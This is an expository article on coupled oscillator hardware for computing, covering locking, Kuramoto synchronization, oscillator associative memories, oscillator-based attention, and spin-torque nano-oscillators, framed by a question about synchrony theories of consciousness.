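# Physical oscillator hardware for neural computation, and whether it could meet synchrony theories of consciousness

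## Oscillators, phase and locking

Oscillator hardware computes with parts that each repeat a physical cycle and affect one another's timing. Engineers build it from magnetic nano-devices, vanadium dioxide switches or loops of ordinary transistors, and they read the result from the relative timing of the cycles. Synchronized brain rhythms are central to several theories of consciousness, and some philosophers doubt that a computer could have them. Godfrey-Smith, in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, argues that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce the brain's electrical oscillations. Would a machine whose parts physically synchronize meet the conditions of those theories, where a digital simulation of the same rhythms would not?

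### Self-sustained oscillation

After a push, a pendulum swings until friction stops it. A clock's pendulum keeps swinging because the clockwork gives it a small push on every swing, at a moment set by the pendulum's position. *Self-oscillation* (Jenkins, 2011) defines a self-sustained oscillator by this control over timing. Its power source has no matching rhythm of its own, and the oscillation determines when the power acts. In forced motion, the rhythm comes from outside, and someone has to tune it.

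People easily confuse self-oscillation with forced resonance. When the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge collapsed in 1940, its own motion was shaping the airflow that drove it. Textbooks often attribute the collapse to forced resonance instead, with the wind shedding whirls of air at the bridge's own frequency. Jenkins points out that a steady wind of 68 km/h would have shed whirls about once a second, while the bridge twisted about once every five seconds.

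A standard model is the van der Pol equation, which the Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol devised in the 1920s for the voltage V in a vacuum-tube circuit:

d²V/dt² − (α − βV²) dV/dt + ω²V = 0

The middle term adds energy when V is small and removes it when V is large. These effects balance at an amplitude of about 2√(α/β). With α = β = 0.2 and ω = 1, a swing that starts at 0.1 grows to about 2, and one that starts at 4 shrinks to about 2. Both settle onto the same closed loop of states, called a limit cycle. An ideal frictionless pendulum also repeats forever, but it has no limit cycle. If something knocks it into a wider swing, it keeps the wider swing.

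If α is large compared with ω, the oscillation is no longer a smooth wave but a series of slow drifts interrupted by abrupt jumps, and the system is called a relaxation oscillator. Jenkins's simplest example is a capacitor that charges until its voltage reaches a threshold, then discharges through a neon lamp, which flashes.

An undisturbed oscillator completes each cycle in a fixed period T, and its natural frequency is ω = 2π/T radians per second, or 1/T hertz. Its phase θ is how far through the cycle it is, expressed as an angle from 0 to 2π. Nakao (2016), *Phase reduction approach to synchronization of nonlinear oscillators*, defines this angle by time rather than by the shape of the loop, so θ always advances at the steady rate ω. A relaxation oscillator that spends nine tenths of its period charging therefore covers nine tenths of its phase (324 degrees) while charging and the other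 36 degrees during the flash.

An oscillator corrects disturbances to its amplitude but not to its phase. If a knock makes the swing too large, the swing returns to the size set by its limit cycle. A knock that puts the oscillator slightly ahead of schedule leaves it ahead by that amount from then on. Small influences on timing can therefore add up over many cycles, which is why very weak coupling can be enough to synchronize two oscillators.

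### Two oscillators

The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens discovered locking in the seventeenth century. According to Razavi's *A Study of Injection Pulling and Locking in Oscillators*, he was ill in bed when he noticed two pendulum clocks on the wall keeping step. The wall carried tiny movements from one clock to the other. A coupling is any physical influence by which one oscillator speeds up or slows down another. In a circuit, it can be as simple as a resistor between two points.

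The simplest useful rule is that an oscillator speeds up when it is behind its partner and slows down when it is ahead, in proportion to the sine of the phase difference:

dθ₁/dt = ω₁ + K sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Here K is the coupling strength, the largest change of rate that either oscillator can cause in the other. Write φ for the phase difference θ₁ − θ₂ and Δω for the difference in natural frequency ω₁ − ω₂. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

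dφ/dt = Δω − 2K sin φ

The oscillators are locked when φ stops changing, which requires sin φ = Δω/2K. Since a sine must lie between −1 and 1, this is possible only if |Δω| ≤ 2K. The locking range, 2K, is the largest difference in natural frequency that the coupling can overcome. Inside this range, two values of φ satisfy the equation, but only the smaller is stable. Near it, an increase in φ strengthens the sine term, which brings φ back down. Near the larger value, an increase weakens the sine term, so φ keeps growing.

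Suppose K is 0.1 Hz, so that the locking range is 0.2 Hz, and the oscillators run naturally at 10.1 Hz and 10.0 Hz. (Measuring K and the frequencies in cycles per second leaves the locking condition unchanged.) The difference of 0.1 Hz is half the range, so sin φ = 0.5 and φ settles at 30 degrees. The faster oscillator slows by 0.05 Hz, the slower one gains 0.05 Hz, and both run at 10.05 Hz with the faster one about 8 milliseconds ahead. This lead persists and keeps the faster oscillator slowed down. Small departures from 30 degrees shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.9 seconds, or roughly nine cycles. Electronic circuits lock much more quickly. Wang and Roychowdhury (2019), in *OIM*, simulated eight coupled 5 MHz circuits, which synchronized within 20 microseconds, about 100 cycles.

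If the first oscillator's natural frequency rises to 10.3 Hz, the difference becomes 0.3 Hz. The coupling can make up only 0.2 Hz, so φ never stops growing. Its rate varies from 0.1 cycles per second near 90 degrees, where the coupling opposes the drift most strongly, to 0.5 near 270 degrees, where the coupling adds most to the drift. The first oscillator gains a full cycle on the second every 4.5 seconds, compared with every 3.3 seconds without coupling. Their average frequencies are about 10.26 and 10.04 Hz, closer together than their natural frequencies but still different. An observer who looked only during the slow stretches might well think they were locked.

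Two oscillators with equal natural frequencies settle in phase when the coupling K is positive and half a cycle apart when K is negative. Nakao illustrates the second case with two frogs calling alternately in a rice field.

Everything so far is mutual locking, in which each oscillator adjusts to the other. In injection locking one side does not adjust. An outside signal with a fixed rhythm drives the oscillator, and since only one of the two rates can change, the equation loses its factor of 2:

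dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ

The locking range falls to K, and the oscillator takes on the signal's frequency instead of settling midway between the two. With K still at 0.1 Hz, a 10.1 Hz oscillator could only just lock to a 10.0 Hz signal, and at that limit it would trail or lead by a quarter-cycle. Adler derived an equation of this type for electronic circuits in *A Study of Locking Phenomena in Oscillators* (1946), and engineers still use it under Adler's name. In Adler's formula, the range widens as the injected signal gets stronger. *Distributed Coherent Optical Computing via Injection-Locked Photonic Networks* (2026) notes that it narrows as the oscillator's quality factor rises, so an oscillator that loses little of its stored energy per cycle is harder to pull off its own frequency. The human body clock locks in a similar way to the 24-hour day, whose length it cannot affect.

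Because of this difference, a recording of matching phases does not by itself establish that the oscillators are coupled. Ten oscillators that all lock to one broadcast signal will agree in phase even if none affects the others. The signal need not be rhythmic. Nakao shows that weak random noise synchronizes identical, unconnected oscillators if they all receive the same noise.

### Many oscillators

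The Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto extended the sine rule to a large population in 1975. Each of N oscillators has its own natural frequency, and each feels all the others equally:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Dividing by N keeps the total pull on each oscillator from growing with the size of the group. For N = 2, it also makes the locking range K instead of the 2K given by the earlier equations. Kuramoto (2026), in *Half a century of the theory of synchronization*, recalls adapting the model from work by the biologist Arthur Winfree, giving a short talk on it in Kyoto, and seeing it go unnoticed for several years. The model is now the standard one in the field.

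To say how synchronized such a group is, picture each oscillator as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face, pointing at its phase. Average the arrows. The length r of the average arrow is the order parameter, and its direction ψ is the phase of the group as a whole:

r e^(iψ) = (1/N) Σⱼ e^(iθⱼ)

If all the phases coincide, r is 1. If they spread evenly round the circle, the arrows cancel and r is 0. The pair that locked 30 degrees apart has an r of 0.97.

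The order parameter also makes the model solvable, because Kuramoto's equation can take the form

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + K r sin(ψ − θᵢ)

This is the injection-locking equation with the group average in place of the outside signal. As *Hydrodynamic synchronization of flagellar oscillators* (2015) describes, an oscillator locks to the average if its natural frequency is within K r of the group's, with a constant phase lag that depends on the difference in frequency, and otherwise it drifts. The oscillators themselves produce the average, so when more of them lock, r rises, the pull on the rest gets stronger, and more can lock.

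Because of this feedback, a synchronised cluster forms only when the coupling exceeds a critical value. Below that value, the spread of natural frequencies prevents locking, and r stays near zero in a large group. If the natural frequencies follow a Lorentzian curve (a bell shape with long tails) with a half-width of 0.1 Hz, the critical coupling is 0.2 Hz. At twice that coupling, r reaches 0.71, and the oscillators within 0.28 Hz of the centre, about 78 percent of the total, lock. The rest keep drifting, so a group can have a strong common rhythm even when about a fifth of its oscillators are not locked to it.

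The number r measures agreement in phase, which is narrower than locking. If half the group locks at phase 0 and the other half at phase π, r is exactly zero even though every oscillator is locked to every other. In small groups, r can also be well above zero by chance; 32 oscillators with random phases typically have an r of about 0.18. Nor does r show where in the group the synchrony is. In 2002 Kuramoto and Dorjsuren Battogtokh found that a ring of identical oscillators could split into a perfectly synchronized region and a disordered one, a pattern later named a "chimera state". A single r for the whole ring would have an intermediate value.

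### From voltages to a phase

Real devices do not come with an angle attached. The state of a circuit is a list of voltages and currents, and the state of a magnetic oscillator is the direction of its magnetization. The method that turns either into one equation for θ is phase reduction, and in Nakao's account it goes like this:

1. Write down the full equations of the isolated device, and find its limit cycle and its period.
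2. Give every point on the cycle a phase that advances at the steady rate ω. Give a point off the cycle the phase of the on-cycle state with which it will eventually coincide.
3. Find out how sensitive the phase is. Apply a tiny kick at one phase, wait for the device to return to its cycle, and record how far ahead or behind schedule it now is. Repeat all round the cycle. The resulting curve, Z(θ), is the phase sensitivity function; when the full equations are known, a computer can calculate it directly.
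4. Treat the influence of the other oscillators as a stream of such kicks. Call that influence p and its small overall strength ε. The device then obeys dθ/dt = ω + ε Z(θ)·p, where the voltages in Z and p take the values they would have on the undisturbed cycle at phase θ.
5. Average over one cycle. The fast variation cancels, and what is left depends only on the differences between phases.

If the averaged influence has the shape of a sine, the outcome is Kuramoto's equation. Other shapes give relatives of it.

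The method assumes a stable cycle and coupling weak enough to keep the device close to that cycle. The natural frequencies must also be close, with differences about as small as the coupling. The error then shrinks with the square of the coupling strength. If a kick pushes the device so far that it can't return to its cycle, its phase is undefined.

*Nonlinear dynamics of a solid-state laser with injection* describes experiments in which lasers followed the simple phase equation when the coupling was well above or well below the locking threshold, but also showed instabilities that the equation could not explain. The equation includes only phase, but a laser's amplitude can also change.

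Kuramoto considers the loss of detail worthwhile because the reduced equation shows what very different systems have in common. A neuron, a magnet and a transistor circuit can all obey the same phase equation, and a digital computer can solve that equation numerically. This complicates the question about consciousness. If physical synchrony matters in a way that simulated synchrony does not, the reason must be something that phase reduction leaves out.

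### The phase energy

In a machine built to compute, the couplings are not all equal. The designer sets a separate strength Jᵢⱼ for each pair of oscillators, positive for pairs that should agree and negative for pairs that should be half a cycle apart. Suppose that all the natural frequencies are the same, and measure each phase φᵢ against a reference that runs at that frequency. The steady rotation then drops out, leaving

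dφᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(φⱼ − φᵢ)

Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, connect this motion to a single quantity, the phase energy:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ cos(φⱼ − φᵢ)

Each pair of oscillators adds −Jᵢⱼ cos(φⱼ − φᵢ) to the total, E. This term is lowest when the two phases agree if the coupling is positive, and when they are opposite if it is negative. E is a score for an arrangement of phases, so the name "energy" is a little misleading. It does not measure the electrical energy the oscillators use, and they draw power the whole time, including after E has stopped changing.

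The phases always run downhill on E, and the proof is short. Change one phase φᵢ slightly and ask how E responds. The phase φᵢ appears twice in the double sum for each partner j, once with Jᵢⱼ and once with Jⱼᵢ. If the couplings are symmetric, so that Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, the two contributions are equal and cancel the factor of ½:

∂E/∂φᵢ = −Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(φⱼ − φᵢ) = −dφᵢ/dt

Each phase therefore moves in the direction that lowers E, at a rate equal to the slope. Adding up the effect of all the phases gives

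dE/dt = −Σᵢ (dφᵢ/dt)² ≤ 0

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so E falls until the phases stop changing. Wang and Roychowdhury write out the same proof in full for a circuit version with an extra locking signal.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the phases settle at the lowest possible E. They stop at whichever local minimum they reach, and a large network may have a great many. Sometimes no arrangement satisfies every coupling. For example, if three oscillators each have a coupling of −1 to the other two, every pair should be half a cycle apart, but three phases can't all be that far from each other. They settle 120 degrees apart instead, with E = −1.5. If each phase had to be either 0 or π, the lowest possible E would be −1.

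Both assumptions matter. If oscillator A affects B differently from the way B affects A, the two contributions no longer match and E can rise. Wang and Roychowdhury show that unequal natural frequencies add a term that tilts the whole landscape, moving the valleys slightly when the differences are small and removing some of them when the differences are large. For the pair of oscillators described earlier, the phase difference slides along a tilted, corrugated surface, and the last valley vanishes at |Δω| = 2K, the edge of the locking range. Past that point the phase difference slides forever. Each full cycle returns the oscillators to the same physical arrangement, but the tilted function has a lower value than before, so it is no longer a true energy of the arrangement. Kuramoto accordingly says that the transition in his model, where the natural frequencies are spread out, has no counterpart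 to the free energy of ordinary physics.

Many computing problems require finding the arrangement with the lowest score, and a designer can often choose the Jᵢⱼ so that E is that score. The network then searches by settling, and its final phases give an answer, though not always the best one.

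## Associative memory in coupled oscillators

An associative memory is a network that recovers a stored pattern from a partial or damaged copy, without the address that ordinary computer memory needs. The standard model is the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Its units take the value +1 or −1, and each one repeatedly updates to match the sign of the weighted sum of the others. Coupled oscillators can also work as an associative memory because their phases change in ways that lower the phase energy. The designer has to choose couplings that put the energy minima at the patterns to be stored.

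### Storing and recalling one pattern

Write a pattern as a list ξ of +1s and −1s, one for each of N oscillators. A +1 stands for phase 0 and a −1 for phase π. The Hebbian rule then sets the couplings:

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

The sum runs over the stored patterns. The coupling is positive between two oscillators that usually match across the patterns and negative between two that usually differ. The rule is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that neurons strengthen their connection when they are active together. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti also adapt the rule to patterns with intermediate phases, such as the grey levels of a photograph, by replacing ξᵢξⱼ with the cosine of the desired phase difference.

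For example, a network of six oscillators might store the single pattern (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1). Oscillators 1, 3 and 4 should share one phase, and 2, 5 and 6 should be half a cycle away. Every coupling is +1/6 or −1/6.

Now damage the third element, so that oscillator 3 starts near 180 degrees instead of 0. At exactly 180 degrees nothing would happen, because every sine in the equations would be zero. The state is like a pencil balanced on its tip, and in a real circuit noise would soon upset it. So start at 170 degrees. All five partners then push oscillator 3 the same way: 1 and 4 attract it towards 0, while 2, 5 and 6 repel it from 180. It also pulls back on them, more weakly. If δ is how far oscillator 3 is out of place relative to the others, the six equations reduce to one:

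dδ/dt = −sin δ

| Time | Error δ of oscillator 3 | Phase energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170° | −0.85 |
| 1 | 153° | −0.92 |
| 2 | 114° | −1.32 |
| 3 | 59° | −2.09 |
| 4 | 24° | −2.43 |
| 5 | 9° | −2.49 |

The unit of time is the reciprocal of the coupling strength, so stronger coupling speeds up the same recovery. Recovery starts slowly because the pull is weak near 180 degrees. The energy approaches −2.5, its lowest possible value.

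The two groups settle at about 28 and 208 degrees instead of returning to exactly 0 and 180, because coupled oscillators push each other equally and in opposite directions, which keeps the average phase fixed. This offset does not affect the memory, which consists only of phase differences.

In an oscillator network, a pattern and its negative are one memory. Reversing every sign in ξ leaves each product ξᵢξⱼ, and so each coupling, unchanged. In a Hopfield network the negative is still a separate state, in which the network can end up by mistake. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich (2000), in *Pattern Recognition Via Synchronization in Phase-Locked Loop Neural Networks*, point out that oscillators avoid this problem, since adding half a cycle to every phase changes no phase difference. As a result, six oscillators have only 32 distinct two-phase patterns, while six Hopfield units have 64. A network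 that needs to tell a black digit on white from a white digit on black could use one extra oscillator to mark which phase means black.

### Interference between memories

When several patterns are stored in the same couplings, each one disturbs the recall of the others. When the network is in one of its stored states, the pattern being recalled contributes a push of size 1 on each element in the right direction. If the patterns are random, every other pattern contributes a push of about 1/√N in a random direction, where N is the number of elements. With M patterns, the total disturbance on each element is therefore about √((M − 1)/N).

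In a Hopfield network of 100 units storing 11 patterns, interference from the other patterns is typically 0.32 times as strong as the push toward the correct state, and it outweighs that push in about one unit in 1,300. With 51 patterns, it is typically 0.71 times as strong and outweighs the push in about one unit in 13. Each wrong unit then pushes the others toward errors, so recall collapses beyond some number of stored patterns.

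Oscillators have a further difficulty, which appears with only two stored patterns. A second pattern for the six-oscillator network, (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1), agrees with the earlier one on oscillators 1, 4 and 5 and disagrees on 2, 3 and 6. When the network stores both, their contributions to every coupling between those two groups cancel. Between oscillators 1 and 2, for example, one pattern contributes −1/6 and the other +1/6. With no coupling between the groups, nothing fixes the angle between them. Turning one group by 180° relative to the other changes one memory into the other, and every state along the way has the same energy, so the network can stop at any of them.

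If the damage to oscillator 3 is repeated, oscillators 2 and 6 bring it back into line with themselves, but all three end up 57 degrees from their positions in the first memory. The result is still nearer to the first memory than to the second, which is at 180 degrees, so rounding to the nearest half-cycle gives the right answer. A Hopfield unit does this rounding at every step, since it can only be +1 or −1. According to Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, exact recall fails in general in the plain phase model, because stored patterns are unstable once there are more than two and retrieval always introduces some error.

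They describe a remedy, which is to add a second coupling between every pair, proportional to sin 2(φⱼ − φᵢ) with strength ε/N. It pushes all phase differences towards 0 or 180 degrees and so digs a pit at each end of the flat valley. The strength needs care, because a large ε also makes damaged patterns stable. In random networks of 1,000 oscillators with ten memories, ε = 0.25 left almost nothing stable except the memories. Their capacity limits for large networks with random patterns look like this:

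| Network | Most patterns | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield, small errors allowed | 0.138N | 138 |
| Hopfield, no errors | N/(4 log N) | 36 |
| Phase oscillators, small errors allowed | 0.042N | 42 |
| Phase oscillators with the extra coupling at ε = 0.25, no errors | 2ε²N/log N | 18 |

Oscillators hold fewer patterns than Hopfield's simpler units. They can also settle into spurious patterns, which match no stored memory. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti simulated a network of 62,500 oscillators, one for each pixel of a 250-by-250 image, and stored two pictures in it. The network cleaned up a noisy copy of one picture, but from other starting phases it could reach a spurious pattern.

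A different layout avoids the limit on the number of memories. *Oscillator-Based Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) arranges the oscillators in a chain of rings, with coupling only between neighbours, and proves that the number of memories grows exponentially with the size of the network. The set of starting states that lead to each memory also keeps a guaranteed minimum size as the network grows. A single ring helps show how the number of memories can grow so fast. Five identical oscillators coupled positively in a ring have three stable arrangements. They can all be in phase, or each can be 72 degrees ahead of or behind the one before, so that the phases make one full turn round the ring. If ten such rings could settle independently, the chain would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, stable states. But the couplings are fixed, so the layout determines which stable patterns exist, and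 a particular picture would have to be translated into one of them to be stored.

### Coupling by difference frequency

The Hebbian rule requires a coupling between every pair of oscillators. A network of 60 oscillators therefore has 1,770 couplings, and changing the memories means resetting all of these couplings. The mathematicians Frank Hoppensteadt and Eugene Izhikevich found a way to avoid this using their theory of weakly connected oscillators, which they set out at length in a 1997 book on neural networks.

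In the theory, two oscillators can be physically connected without affecting each other's timing. If their frequencies differ by much more than the coupling can overcome, the pushes that advance an oscillator's phase and those that delay it cancel over many cycles. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich (1998), in *Canonical Models in Mathematical Neuroscience*, conclude that interaction is strongest between nearly equal frequencies, weaker near simple ratios, and practically absent otherwise. They simulated two nerve cells with standard equations. When the cells fired at the same frequency, a jolt to the first shifted the timing of the second. At frequencies close to a 4:5 ratio, the second cell was relatively insensitive to the first.

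They compare this to FM radio, with frequency selecting the channel and phase carrying the message. They suggest that a brain could regroup its neurons by changing their frequencies, without changing any synapse. The mathematics shows that this is possible, but the idea that brains do it remains a conjecture.

For a computer, the useful consequence is that many oscillators can share one wire without interfering, until someone deliberately links a pair. The patent by Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich, *Oscillatary neurocomputers with dynamic connectivity*, describes how. All the oscillators connect to a common medium, and an outside signal a(t) varies the strength of the coupling through that medium:

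dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + ε a(t) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Take three oscillators at 10, 11 and 13 kHz. Their differences are 1 kHz (first and second), 2 kHz (second and third) and 3 kHz (first and third). With a(t) constant, each sine term swings back and forth at its difference frequency and averages to zero. Now let a(t) be a 1 kHz tone. Multiplying two rhythms produces new ones at the sum and the difference of their frequencies:

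- For the first and second oscillators, 1 kHz times 1 kHz gives 2 kHz and 0. The part at 0 doesn't oscillate, so it survives averaging and acts as a steady coupling, ½ε sin(φⱼ − φᵢ).
- For the second and third, 2 kHz times 1 kHz gives 3 kHz and 1 kHz, and both average out.
- For the first and third, 3 kHz times 1 kHz gives 4 kHz and 2 kHz, which average out too.

The tone couples one pair of oscillators and leaves the other two pairs uncoupled. An inverted tone makes the coupling negative. To store the pattern (+1, +1, −1), the signal needs a 1 kHz tone for the pair that should agree and inverted tones at 2 and 3 kHz for the pairs that should differ. One signal carries all the Hebbian couplings, so N oscillators need N physical connections instead of the roughly N² in a fully wired network.

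If the frequencies had been 10, 11 and 12 kHz, two pairs would differ by 1 kHz, and a 1 kHz tone would link both. No signal could set those two couplings separately, so the differences must all be distinct. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich demonstrated the overlap with five circuits whose frequencies were in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5. A signal at frequency 2 linked circuits 1, 3 and 5 in one group and 2 and 4 in another. A signal at frequency 3 linked 1 with 4 and 2 with 5. They also report that a signal at frequency 1 linked nothing, which seems to conflict with the rule, since every neighbouring pair differs by 1.

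A Golomb ruler is a set of marks in which every pair is a different distance apart. The shortest one with 8 marks is 34 units long, and the shortest with 16 marks is 177. Going from 8 to 16 oscillators therefore requires about five times the frequency range, so the scheme uses fewer wires but needs more bandwidth.

Recall has two stages. First, the signal carries the couplings for the damaged picture alone, which forces the phases to match that picture. Then the signal switches to the couplings for all the memories, and the phases move to the nearest memory. In a simulation with 60 oscillators, the network recalled images of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

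Unlike those in the networks described so far, this machine's oscillators keep their separate frequencies. They influence one another's phases but never lock, so their actual phases keep drifting relative to one another. Each oscillator does settle at a steady lead or lag relative to the phase its own frequency alone would give it.

The design from 2000 does lock. It uses phase-locked loops, common radio circuits that adjust an internal oscillator until it tracks an incoming signal, with a shared frequency and individually wired connections. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich prove that with symmetric connections such a network always reaches a steady pattern of phases. The proof covers three of the circuits' four standard waveforms, excluding the sawtooth. In simulation, 60 loops recovered a "1" from a distorted version. They leave open how large the network could be, how phase noise would affect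 it, and what the major advantages of oscillatory memory are.

### Working circuits

Hardware came more than a decade after the theory, and it is small in scale. Hölzel and Krischer (2011), in *Pattern recognition with simple oscillating circuits*, built the shared-medium design from eight van der Pol oscillators, running at 28 to 73 kHz and connected through one variable resistor. They stored three patterns, any two of which agreed on exactly half the elements. They then tested one pattern in eight trials, corrupting a different element each time. The circuit corrected the error in seven trials, taking about a twentieth of a second, or a few thousand cycles. A phase counted as correct if it was within 90 degrees of its target.

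The recalled pattern didn't last, because the phase differences soon drifted away from 0 and 180 degrees. The drift was slow enough for the pattern to be read first, which takes at most one cycle of the slowest oscillator. Patterns that agree on exactly half their elements produce the flat valleys described above, so small frequency errors would easily shift the phases. Frequency errors probably caused the failed trial too. In simulations of eight oscillators, recall was reliable with frequency errors below one part in 100,000, began to fail at about that level, and was useless above one part in 10,000. Sixteen oscillators tolerated roughly ten times more error than eight.

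Hölzel and Krischer call their device a processor rather than a store, because the signal generator holds the memories and the oscillators retain nothing once the signal is erased. In *A robust autoassociative memory with coupled networks of Kuramoto-type oscillators*, Heger and Krischer (2016) list the faults of earlier oscillator memories as uncertain recognition, rapid growth in wiring and complicated external signals. They propose an architecture in which the possible outputs are isolated from one another, with no valley connecting them, and they tested it in simulation.

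More recent hardware stores the memories in the couplings themselves. *Hardware Implementation of Ring Oscillator Networks Coupled by BEOL Integrated ReRAM* (Choi, van Bodegraven and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2-by-2 network of ring oscillators, which are loops of ordinary transistors, connected through a grid of resistive memory cells. Each cell has a programmable resistance, so it both stores a coupling and applies it. This was the first hardware oscillator network to use resistive memory for its couplings, and the team at IBM and Eindhoven University of Technology presents it as a proof of concept for large integrated networks. Dense coupling again requires a separate element for each connection, although the grid is compact.

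None of these results shows that the memory depends on oscillation. Hopfield's network does the same task with units that hold a level instead of oscillating, and it holds more patterns in the standard comparison. *Perspectives of Using Oscillators for Computing and Signal Processing*, a 2018 survey of the wider field, found few clear arguments for using oscillators in place of other analog components and almost no benchmarks comparing the two. Its best suggestions for oscillators include sharing one link among many frequencies, which is the Hoppensteadt–Izhikevich idea.

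### Attention

Associative memory closely resembles attention, an operation in transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models. Attention sets how much each word in a text draws on each of the others. Every word has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers. The network scores each query against every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average further information about the words. As in recall, the query acts as a partial cue and the best-matching keys supply the answer.

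In Allibhoy and Pasqualetti's oscillator version of attention, each query has a free oscillator and each key has an anchor with a fixed phase. A digital computer calculates how well the query matches each key and sets the coupling to that key's anchor accordingly. The free oscillator settles at a compromise between the anchors' phases, closest to the anchors it is most strongly coupled to. A circuit then measures how well the free oscillator lines up with each anchor, and these measurements are the attention weights. The method performed slightly worse than standard attention on two tests, spotting keywords and making verbs agree with their subjects. The tests used generalized oscillators whose states are directions in 32 dimensions, rather than the two dimensions of an ordinary oscillator, whose phase is a point on a circle.

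*Coupled Dynamical System for Sparsemax Attention* (Sun and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary phases and obtains one kind of attention, sparsemax, exactly. Standard attention gives every word some weight, whereas sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. For scores of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.2, the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0, compared with roughly 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 in standard attention.

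Here each key is an oscillator, and oscillators with fixed phases represent the query. A control circuit adds up the readings from all the keys and adjusts a shared signal, which lowers every reading if the total is too high and raises every reading if it is too low, until the weights sum to 1. The shared signal acts as the threshold.

Sun and Huang simulated this in a language model with 51.5 million parameters and in an image classifier. With ideal components, the results matched exact sparsemax. They then limited the queries and keys to 4 bits of precision and added 5 percent noise, without retraining either model. The language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 11 percent, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 91.0 to about 90 percent. No one has yet built the hardware, and the control circuit would be a new component.

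In both designs, the oscillators that carry the answer are not directly coupled to one another. They respond to fixed phases, which is closer to injection locking than to mutual synchronization, and in the sparsemax design they also share a control signal. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti propose coupling the free oscillators so that words could influence one another's attention. In earlier work with a Boltzmann machine, a network of randomly switching units, a similar change improved on standard attention, but the oscillator version remains a proposal.

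## Spin-torque nano-oscillators

Oscillator memories need many units for each pattern they hold, so engineers want oscillators small enough to pack together by the thousand. A spin-torque nano-oscillator is a magnetic device, usually well under a micrometre across, in which a steady current keeps the magnetization circling, which produces a microwave voltage. Physicists have used groups of three and four of these devices to classify signals. They have also synchronized more than 100,000 oscillators of a related type in an array, but have not yet used that array to compute.

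### From a steady current to a microwave voltage

Every electron has spin, a fixed amount of angular momentum that also makes it a tiny magnet. In an ordinary current the spins point in all directions. A magnetic tunnel junction, the most popular kind of spin-torque oscillator, lines them up and uses them to push on a magnet:

1. The junction has two magnetic layers with about a nanometre of insulator between them. The fixed layer is hard to disturb, while the magnetization of the free layer can turn.
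2. A steady current flows through the fixed layer, which aligns the electrons' spins with its own magnetization.
3. The electrons tunnel through the insulator into the free layer and pass angular momentum to it. This exerts a twisting force, the spin torque, on the free layer's magnetization.
4. A disturbed magnetization circles round the local magnetic field, much as a leaning top circles the vertical, and normally spirals back to rest as damping drains its energy. If the current flows in the right direction, the torque opposes the damping. Above a threshold current it cancels the damping, and the circling continues.
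5. Electrons tunnel more easily when the two magnetizations point the same way. As the free layer's magnetization circles, the junction's resistance therefore rises and falls, and a steady current through a varying resistance gives a varying voltage.

González, Litvinenko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spintronic devices as next-generation computation accelerators* that the same junction can also act as a fast two-state switch, and that computer memories already use it that way. Chip makers therefore know how to manufacture it. When the junction is used as an oscillator, it fits Jenkins's definition of self-sustained motion because the supply is steady and the magnet sets the rhythm.

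### Tuning and locking

The oscillator's frequency depends on the size of its swing, and the current controls the size of the swing. Kumar, Litvinenko and colleagues (2023), in *Mutual synchronization in spin torque and spin Hall nano-oscillators*, give a simplified model. Let p be the power of the oscillation, which is the square of its amplitude, and I the current:

damping = Γ(1 + Qp)

drive from the spin torque = σI(1 − p)

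frequency = ω₀ + Np

Here Γ is the natural damping rate, σ is the efficiency of the torque, and Q and N are constants of the device. The swing settles where drive and damping are equal, which gives

p = (σI − Γ)/(σI + QΓ)

This is positive only when the current I exceeds the threshold Γ/σ. With Q = 3, p is 0.20 at twice the threshold and 0.43 at four times the threshold. The frequency shifts by N times p. N can be positive or negative, depending partly on the angle of the applied magnetic field.

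The same dependence widens the locking range. In Adler's equation an outside signal acts only on the phase. Here it also holds the amplitude slightly above or below its normal value, which moves the oscillator's own frequency towards the signal's. If F is the locking range without this effect, the actual range is

Δ = F√(1 + ν²), where ν = N/(QΓ + σI)

ν measures how strongly power affects frequency, relative to how strongly the device restores its power after a disturbance. At ν = 3, the locking range is 3.2 times as wide as at ν = 0. The phase equation keeps Adler's form, and the amplitude's only effect is to make a constant in it larger.

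For two oscillators that act on each other, the delay of the coupling matters too. If Ω is the coupling strength and β is the delay expressed as an angle, they can lock when

|ω₁ − ω₂| < 2Ω√(1 + ν²) |cos(β − arctan ν)|

With no delay, ν cancels out and the locking range is 2Ω, the same as the 2K of the simple sine rule. With ν = 3, the range rises to 6.3Ω at a delay of 72 degrees and falls to zero at 162 degrees. A highly tunable oscillator therefore locks to its neighbours over a wide range only if their influence arrives at a suitable point in its cycle.

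### Spin Hall oscillators and kinds of coupling

In a spin Hall nano-oscillator, the current runs along a film of heavy metal such as tungsten, which deflects electrons with opposite spins to opposite sides. Spin builds up at the film's surface without any net flow of charge towards it and diffuses into a magnetic film on top, where it cancels the damping as in a tunnel junction. The two films usually narrow to a neck tens of nanometres wide or less, where the current is dense enough to start the oscillation.

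Spin Hall devices are simpler to make than tunnel junctions, and researchers can observe their magnetic film directly with a microscope, but their signal is weak. Their resistance changes by about 1 percent as the magnetization turns, whereas the resistance of a tunnel junction can change by about 100 percent.

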